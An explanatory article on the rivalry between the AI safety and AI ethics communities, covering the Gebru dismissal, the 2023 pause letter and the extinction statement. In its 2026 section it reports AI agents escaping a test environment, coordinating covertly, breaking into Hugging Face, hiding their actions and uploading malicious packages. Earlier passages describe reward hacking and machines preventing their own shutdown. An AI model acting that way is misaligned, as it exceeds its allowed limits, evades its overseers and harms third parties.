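# AI safety, AI ethics and the people harmed by AI: the dispute over priorities and the attempts at alliance

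## Who are the AI safety and AI ethics communities, and who are the harmed groups?

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers, funders and campaigners who try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. People in AI safety worry mainly that AI systems will become so capable that humanity loses control of them and perhaps does not survive. People in AI ethics worry mainly about the harm AI does now, for instance when face recognition software points the police to the wrong person, and about who should answer for it. The two communities overlap, but their members have argued for years over which dangers deserve attention, funding and legislation. The dispute also affects the data workers who label and rate the material AI systems learn from, and the artists and writers whose work supplies much of that material. Most of these people belong to neither community.

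Neither community's name is exact. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two labels are used only for convenience, and "AI alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue what humans want, is sometimes a third camp and sometimes part of one of the two. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to both labels. They argue that biased police software is a safety issue for the person it affects, and that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position.

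### AI safety

AI safety began with arguments about existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. On Bostrom's scale, a conventional world war is an "endurable" risk, and so is a Nazi-style empire that collapses after ten years, because humanity could recover. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that such an event could still be the end for many individuals and for persecuted groups. A good part of the later dispute is about this difference between the survival of humanity and the survival of individuals or groups. Bristow and colleagues point out that people in AI ethics use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular persons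 or communities.

Concern about AI grew out of an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He thought machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves repeatedly and would soon leave human intelligence far behind, a process he called the "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from it. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained this aim with Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. He also wrote a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), for an academic volume that Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), named for a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at practically all mental tasks, brought the subject to a much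 larger public.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is interested in both fields and says his heart is on the safety side. His paper *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) presents the safety argument in three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever abilities it takes to gain control of the world. Second, developers may do this in the not too distant future. Third, unless they make sure of the machine's goals, it may end up with goals quite different from ours and put those ahead of human welfare.

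Two theses support the last step. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with any degree of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain means are useful for nearly every final goal, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching the machine off. Häggström concedes that nobody has proved all this as one proves a theorem, but he thinks it has stood up to criticism well enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

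Most of that was philosophy. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the field a programme that machine learning engineers could work on. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and they explained five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
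- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot for an office without messes, and it disables its own vision so that it finds none.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should check with people before it throws out something that might be theirs, but it cannot ask every time.
- Safe exploration: the robot may try out new ways of mopping, but must not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

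None of these involves a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative. They also said they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, still connect these problems to older worries, linking the vase to Bostrom's paperclips and the problem of oversight to the question of how anyone could supervise a superintelligence.

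Much of the field's money, and many of its people, came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good by quantitative reasoning. The movement first focused on global poverty, but many of its thinkers later turned to existential risk, partly because of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists commonly assume that a person in the far future counts as much as a person alive today. Extinction would prevent all those future lives, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh large benefits to people alive today.

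The movement's best-known funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Her brother Dario, the first-named author of *Concrete Problems*, runs the company. These details come from Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*. *Concrete Problems* had already thanked Karnofsky for his comments in 2016, along with Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to start effective altruism. It also acknowledged a grant to one of its authors from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. Texas Public Radio tries to separate effective altruists, who fund the work, from "safetyists", who do research and campaign. That distinction is hard to maintain, since the same guide lists Yudkowsky,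 a researcher and campaigner, under effective altruism.

### AI ethics

AI ethics, by contrast, started with systems already in use. It grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), it gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. As Roytburg and Miller describe the difference, a safety researcher tends to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher suspects that the system has absorbed and spread old inequalities, and asks whose interests the objective represented.

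AI ethics researchers typically audit products already on sale. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face in a photograph as male or female. In two collections of faces that researchers already used for testing, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

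On the whole sample the programs looked respectable, with accuracy between 87.9% and 93.7%. The averages hid a great deal:

| Program | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the sample but accounted for well over half of the errors. To check whether worse photographs of the African members could explain this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. The gap remained, and every error Microsoft's program made in this group involved a darker-skinned woman. The audit covers three products as they stood in the spring of 2017, and it tests a narrower task than identifying a person, which is what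 the police care about. Within those limits, it is hard evidence because anyone could count the errors, and no such evidence was then available for arguments about superintelligence.

*Gender Shades* appeared in 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now called FAccT. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same year. These are the main venues for AI ethics, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted 1,775 papers in their proceedings up to July 2025. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its research comes out as preprints and blog posts. To assemble a comparable set of safety research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to extend an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

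AI ethics also has its own institutes. The researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society in New York in 2014, and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute there in 2017. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research while she was auditing a Microsoft product, and later co-led Google's ethics team. She left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later.

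### The stereotypes and where they mislead

Bristow and colleagues describe the caricature of each camp that circulates in public debate, then debunk it. They advise readers who are short of time to skip to the debunking.

| | AI ethics, in caricature | AI safety, in caricature |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Inequality, bias, mistreatment of workers, environmental damage | Human extinction through a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
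| Root of the problem | Social: prejudice and inequality, which technology amplifies | Technical: the difficulty of putting complex human aims into code |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Developers | Have a great deal of control and should answer for what they build | Have some control, but geopolitics and competition decide much of the outcome |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects both | Takes its motivation from both |

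Many people hold both concerns. In a sentence quoted by Häggström, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, says that replacement by smarter machines is a graver threat than bias and discrimination, but that the latter also need urgent action. Roytburg and Miller sorted conference papers by keywords typical of each field. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers, 27% had matched only safety terms, 22% only ethics terms, and 51% both. The last figure is generous, since a single term from the other field is enough to count an author as mixed, but it is still hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps.

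A survey of experts had similar results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's replies in between. Participants picked the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied at 21.6%. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have drawn 12.5%, so participants did favour some risks, but these came from both communities' lists. Anyone who expected the worst in the 2030s had a reason to choose other risks, because the question only covered the period to 2030.

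The caricature of AI safety is most plainly wrong about longtermism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to say that safety practitioners are uniformly committed to a strong form of longtermism. Worrying about extinction doesn't require longtermism either, since someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within ten years fears for people who are alive now. Häggström wants to stop calling the two fields "near-term" and "long-term" for much the same reason, as many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years.

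Texas Public Radio also describes three camps besides AI safety and AI ethics: "effective accelerationists", who want faster development and little regulation; a populist right that fears for jobs, children and religion; and a group that regards AI as a powerful but normal technology and rejects both utopian and apocalyptic stories about it.

### Data workers, artists and writers

Data workers label data, rate the output of AI models or moderate content, often for outsourcing firms or online task platforms rather than the AI company itself. A worker might draw outlines around pedestrians for a self-driving car, choose the better of two chatbot answers, or read descriptions of violence so that a filter learns to block them. Developers use choices between answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Workers often complain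 of low pay and disturbing material. Workers in Nairobi, a centre of the trade, formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, and Kenyan workers also run the Data Labelers Association. Turkopticon organises people who do piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform.

The artists in this dispute are largely illustrators, photographers and concept artists, who design characters and scenery for films and games. AI companies trained image generators on enormous numbers of pictures from the web, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. Clients can now generate in seconds the sort of picture that illustrators used to sell. Artists' organizations include the Concept Art Association in the United States and the European Guild for Artificial Intelligence Regulation. They do not speak for every artist, and some artists use the generators themselves.

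Writers (novelists, journalists, translators, screenwriters) face a similar problem with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from books and articles and produce text that competes with writers' work. Their organisations differ in strength. The Authors Guild in the United States and the Society of Authors in Britain are associations that advise, lobby and support legal action. The Writers Guild of America is a union of screenwriters that bargains with the studios, and its demands in its 2023 strike included limits on AI.

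### Belonging to a group, speaking for it and studying it

A content moderator in Nairobi belongs to a harmed group. A union officer whom the moderators elected speaks for them, and they can vote that officer out. A sociologist who interviews moderators may well know more about the trade than any single moderator, but no one has chosen the sociologist to speak for them.

One person can combine these roles, and the leadership of an organisation can pass from one group to another. Two academics, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, built Turkopticon as a tool for workers, and workers now lead it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru are Black women, and their audit concerned errors that fell most heavily on people like themselves. No one elected them to carry it out, and no one needed to, because the accuracy of an error rate doesn't depend on who measures it. A mandate matters when someone claims to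 know what a group wants or would accept in a bargain. AI safety campaigners face a similar problem when they speak for future generations, who cannot elect anyone.

AI ethics research centres on the experience of affected communities, though with varying rigour and success, according to Bo and colleagues. In AI safety, they say, the most established form of contact with ordinary people is RLHF, in which people supply a training signal but are not the subject of the research. Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers from across both fields, recruited mainly through one international conference, and found that 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe. The sample is limited, but it suggests that most people who study AI's harms live far from the data workers of Nairobi.

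## How did the disagreement become a public quarrel?

The disagreement began before the public quarrel. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) quotes Gebru as saying, before she joined Google, that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community." Few people outside the field had reason to notice such remarks until December 2020, when Google parted with her over a paper on language models. The paper had nothing to do with extinction, but it matters to the quarrel because of its account of what a language model is and because of what Gebru concluded from the way Google treated her.

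### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, which Gebru led with Margaret Mitchell. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of these systems. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together, with help from a graduate student and several members of Gebru's team.

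In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model ought to be. They defined a language model as a system that learns to predict a word or character from the text around it. In 2019 Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues argued against this growth using other researchers' findings and ran no experiments of their own.

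Part of the case against large language models was the energy used to train them. An earlier study had estimated that training one model, while a program searched for its best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That was an extreme example, since a single training run of the basic BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues cared mostly about who was harmed and who benefited. People in the Maldives and in the flooded parts of Sudan were living with the effects of climate change, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

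They also distrusted the training text. Even a huge collection of web pages overrepresents some points of view, because some people write far more of the web than others. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering could make this worse. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing a word from a list of about 400 "bad" ones, most of them about sex, which left less text from sites that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

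The parrot in the title comes from the paper's argument about meaning. As models beat one test of language understanding after another, researchers were putting a great deal of work into new ones. Bender and colleagues thought much of this effort was wasted, because the models had been trained only on the form of language. They wrote that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probability and "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because they assume that whoever wrote a fluent text meant something by it. An extremist group could exploit this by filling a message board with posts from imaginary members. Harm can also occur without malice, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

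Anyone who accepts this picture has little reason to see the next, bigger model as a step towards a mind that could take over the world, while people who expect size to bring real ability will see the same growth as a warning. In 2020, though, people were not yet arguing about this difference.

### Fired or resigned?

Google's managers had known about the paper for some time. Jeff Dean, the head of the research division, told Gebru in the autumn that he would learn from reading it, according to Simonite. But in November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, and gave her until the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections that he could read aloud to Gebru but not hand to her. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page answer and asked how she might revise the paper. Kacholia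 replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn it.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open procedure for future research. Otherwise she would leave after giving her team time to prepare. In the other, sent to a list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, she told them to stop writing documents about diversity, saying it made no difference, and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

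Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. She added that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager.

Google has always said that Gebru resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains her message to the list and Dean's message giving staff the company's side. Dean wrote that the reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had then made demands and said she would leave if Google did not meet them, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru says that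 Google fired her, and that racism, sexism and censorship played a part.

On the undisputed facts, "fired" is the better word. Gebru had offered to leave later and on a condition, but Google chose the day and gave her other email as an additional reason. Dean's point about the deadline is stronger, although Simonite reports that the paper had already passed Google's internal review, and Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began.

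The complaint about scholarship is weak. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft had 128 references and did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Fortune (2020) reported that members of Gebru's former team also disputed Dean's version. Reviewers for the FAccT conference accepted the paper.

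It is still unclear why Google reacted so strongly. Some employees pointed to the money language models could bring in through search and advertising. Others suspected a rival team, or managers who had grown tired of Gebru's complaints about how Google treated women and Black employees. Two weeks later, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the outcome was only about the paper.

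By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. The company accused her of taking confidential documents out of its systems. The paper appeared in March and listed Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether". FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to its chief executive to question how serious he was about preventing harm from AI.

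In the same interview Gebru said she no longer understood how anyone could expect technology companies to regulate themselves. She wanted more research independent of corporations and the military, and a large say for the people most affected by a technology from the start. These views led easily to distrust of AI safety research, much of which took place inside AI companies or relied on donors who had made their fortunes in technology.

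### The pause letter and the reply

Gebru took that step at the end of 2022 in an essay for WIRED, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. It came out just after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's richest donors. OpenAI released ChatGPT at about the same time, and millions of people who had never heard of a language model began using one.

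On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It gave its reasons as questions, which appear in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). It asked whether people should let machines flood the channels of information with propaganda, whether they should automate even the fulfilling jobs, whether they should develop non-human minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

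In its letter, the institute wrote that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, and that developers should wait until they are confident that a powerful system will do good and that its risks are manageable. It also cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to have an independent review before training a new system, and to limit how fast the computing power behind such systems grows. The institute replied, "That point is now."

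More than 2,000 people signed within days, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. A few signatures were fake, including those for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute therefore began verifying new names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other donor on its list.

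The institute had cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support of its case, and the paper's authors objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4 and that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. On Twitter, Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

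Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major then wrote a joint reply, which DAIR (2023), Gebru's institute, published on 31 March. They agreed with more of the letter than the tone of their reply suggests.

| Passage in the pause letter | Answer in the reply |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic | Agreed. The authors had raised the idea in their 2021 paper. |
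| "Powerful digital minds" with "human-competitive intelligence" | Fearmongering and hype. Such language makes people trust the software and moves responsibility from the builders to the machine. |
| Unelected technology leaders must not decide | Agreed, but neither should academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. |
| Society must adapt to great economic and political disruption | The race is a series of choices that companies make for profit, and regulation can change them. |
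| A pause of at least six months | No verdict on the pause. Companies should have to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and answer for what their products produce. |

The authors blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. They named three harms that they said the letter did not address: the exploitation of workers together with massive data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to a footnote that listed eugenics among potentially catastrophic technologies, replying that eugenics had already done real harm and was still doing it.

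The letter did address some of these harms, despite the reply's charge that it addressed none. The institute had asked about propaganda and untruth, objected to leaving the decisions to a few technology leaders, and proposed watermarks, which the reply praised. But the four researchers who wrote the reply were right about labour and data. They demanded a say for workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output, artists whose work companies had taken, gig workers, and migrants facing automated border controls. The letter had treated jobs as something AI might abolish in the future, and had passed over the people whose work and pictures had already been used to build AI systems. However, the reply also came from researchers, and no union or artists' association signed it with them.

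Both documents rejected the idea that AI companies should set the pace by themselves, so a joint demand for outside review and disclosure was conceivable. In their reply, the letter's critics did not seek one, because they believed the letter's talk of powerful minds helped the companies it was meant to restrain.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the heads of two of the companies building the most advanced systems, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

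Unlike the March letter, which had made demands of these companies, the May statement asked nothing of anyone, so people who agreed on very little else could easily sign it. AI safety campaigners considered it a great success because leading scientists and the heads of leading companies had signed it, after years in which others had treated the subject as science fiction. Critics noticed that the people warning of extinction were selling the product. Bender wrote in 2023 that "AI doomerism" was a form of hype, because saying that software could take over the world makes it sound amazing.

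In June the FAccT community published its own Statement on AI Harms and Policy, which was milder than the March reply. The signatories welcomed the new calls for AI that protects the public interest, and reminded policymakers that their field had been studying the harms for years and already had tools for auditing and resisting AI systems. They asked governments to use those tools.

Others were less polite. In an opinion piece that TRT World ran that spring, one writer argued that longtermism has a "racist backdrop" and pursues human well-being in the far future at the expense of the present. Many people in AI safety would not recognise themselves in this description. The writer concluded that language models do not threaten "our" civilisation but do threaten the existence of a large and already marginalised part of it. This writer, too, used the wider sense of "existential", but to dismiss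 the narrower one.

By 2025 each side had published a book. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*, which treated talk of existential risk as a scam.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had hired Mitchell after her time at Google. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking skills in what it thought was a closed environment, and had told them not to go onto the open internet. METR, a safety organisation that investigated the case, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on boards they had set up without permission, and that about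 700 had joined the attack. Some tried to hide what they were doing.

More cases followed. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta disclosed one. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used code library. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been active on RubyGems and called their actions "benign". Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face case, wrote that it felt to her like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

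In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly" believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who was staying at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

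The public now heard two kinds of claim together. The break-ins had happened, and investigators could read tens of thousands of messages that the agents had left. Hubinger's 10% and Cotra's 50% were personal judgements, and Cotra's was an estimate of progress as a share of an unknown total. A person could accept everything in the investigators' reports and still think extinction was far-fetched. In the argument that followed, people on both sides often treated the two kinds of claim as one.

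When somebody asked Gebru to debunk a popular account of the Hugging Face attack that made the agents sound rather human, she answered that she had not spent decades on research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". She later jokingly apologised for suggesting that the Cookie Monster was not real. Her answer did not explain how 1,200 programs had come to coordinate a break-in. The 2021 paper was also of limited help, because it dealt with systems that produce text, and a program may be able to get into a server whether or not it understands what it is doing.

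Bender raised a more serious objection. She lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", meaning that the press was treating people inside the AI industry as the authorities on its dangers. The grievance was familiar to those who had watched Google overrule its own ethics team in 2020. Coxon and Hubinger did have inside knowledge of how the companies worked, which makes them good witnesses to whether a company takes care. But nobody, including them, has a track record that would show whether they can estimate the probability of extinction.

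### A split on the left

Many who objected to the warnings were on the political left, and so were some who took them seriously. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) argued against fellow leftists who dismissed the danger. The British writer Richard Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine in the United States, had asked how AI was supposed to kill literally everyone.

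Phillips explains their attitude with the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined it in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do and so helps the firms that sell it. Phillips grants that the suspicion is reasonable after the hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after earlier predictions of doom that failed. But he points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does come in the end. Independent academics, whistleblowers and the governor of the Bank of England were also worried about dangers from advanced AI, and they had no such product to sell. He thinks one can consider extinction unlikely and still expect far more harm than the critics allow. He was prompted to write by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's plan to ban superintelligence, which had made the question a practical one for the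 American left.

The Nation was harsher on the sceptics. It doubted the theory of a marketing trick because Coxon was denouncing his employer as he left, and because outsiders had often uncovered the break-ins. It conceded that years of grim warnings from executives had not kept investors away, with Anthropic heading for a stock market launch at a likely value of $2 trillion. But the public was becoming more hostile. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

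That poll is weaker evidence against the critics' theory than it seems. The critics think talk of doom is aimed at investors, and investors may welcome a product that alarms everyone else. Coxon's resignation is better evidence, but it shows only that he meant what he said, and an executive can still profit from an employee's sincere warning.

Ball took the other side in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect on 7 October. He found it odd that a junior researcher had set off a panic with claims that Bostrom and others had been making for years. He objected that the AI industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and did not want to argue over probabilities. In his view, the industry's leaders had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and had perhaps come to believe it themselves. Journalists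 and politicians lacked the means to question them, so they assumed that the people who make a technology know best where it leads.

This is Bender's objection at greater length. It is strong against Hubinger's number but weaker against the reports of break-ins, because outsiders had investigated some of them. One can even read those reports as Gebru and her co-authors would have in 2023, as accounts of companies that fail to control their products and ought to answer for the damage. The Nation came close to that reading when it described the engineers as nowhere near competent to handle the problems they had created.

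Gebru had become one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. In 2026 she received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the alternative Nobel, for her criticism of the concentration of power in AI. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises an interview she gave to Paula Newton of CNN late that year. American senators had warned in November that AI might develop faster than the state and businesses could protect banks, hospitals and power grids.

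Gebru objected to treating AI chiefly as a matter of national security. She said that scenarios about autonomous machines and rivalry with other countries draw attention away from discrimination by algorithms, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. When AI is treated only as a security issue, decisions about it can also drop out of public debate. She told viewers that "we all have the ability to act" and wanted citizens to help decide which technologies should be built and who should answer for them.

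## What do the two sides disagree about?

The two sides disagree about which danger should come first, what counts as evidence of danger, what AI systems can do, what causes the harm, and why their opponents think as they do. Gebru was disputing several of these points at once when she told CNN that scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from discrimination. A person can agree with one side on some questions and with the other side on the rest. For example, someone may find the evidence for present harms far better and still fear extinction more.

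### Which danger comes first

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. He told CNN that Gebru's ideas were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. When Rolling Stone India asked whether he stood by this for *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), he said he did, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

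Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, also ranked extinction above AI's other dangers a few days after the extinction statement came out. He said in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". He appeared with Yoshua Bengio and Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI.

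Critics have quoted only part of what each man said. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, leaves out Hinton's clause about urgency and uses the two remarks to argue that the AI safety field doesn't regard harm to Black people as catastrophic. Häggström found the same 14-word cut in a paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, and called it malicious. Tegmark's remark came near the end of an answer in which he had strongly supported what Petty said about false arrests and police surveillance. He had also refused to choose between the two kinds of risk, saying that choosing would be like giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from preventing strokes.

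Read in full, the remarks are more favorable to AI ethics, but both men put extinction first, and Tegmark's reason is weaker than it sounds. An asteroid that killed everyone would also end all other problems, yet few people conclude that preventing asteroid strikes should take priority over reducing hunger. How much to spend on a danger depends on how likely it is and on what the money can achieve. The comparison with medicine doesn't settle priorities either, because a health ministry that funds work on both cancer and strokes still has to decide where to spend the next million.

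Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute and now president of the organisation behind the messaging app Signal, gave the sharpest answer. In an interview with Slate, quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said the argument about extinction implies that the threats already facing low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe are not big enough to care about until they also threaten the most privileged. She was more personal in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, where she took Hinton's remark to CNN to mean that present harms "aren't existential to me", and said that he had millions of dollars and those harms would never touch him.

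This fails as an argument about extinction, which would kill the poor along with the rich. A data worker in Nairobi has as much to lose from it as Hinton does, and neither Hinton nor Tegmark had asked anyone to wait. Whittaker has a stronger case about who had spoken up, and when. She had organised Google employees against a contract for military drones and had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had said nothing in public about Gebru's dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. Petty told Democracy Now! that people in AI ethics had always been willing to cooperate, while companies had closed their ethics departments. Bengio objected that he had worked on a declaration about ethics and social injustice in 2016, so the criticism doesn't apply to everyone who signed. Even where it does apply, the signatories' record has no bearing on how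 likely extinction is.

### An invented example

The dispute over priorities is partly about how likely AI is to kill everyone. To use invented figures, suppose that hospitals use a faulty program that is certain to kill 20,000 patients, and that there is also a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths from extinction (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) is then 80 million, which is 4,000 times the number killed by the faulty program. If the chance of extinction is instead one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, which is less than half the number killed by the program.

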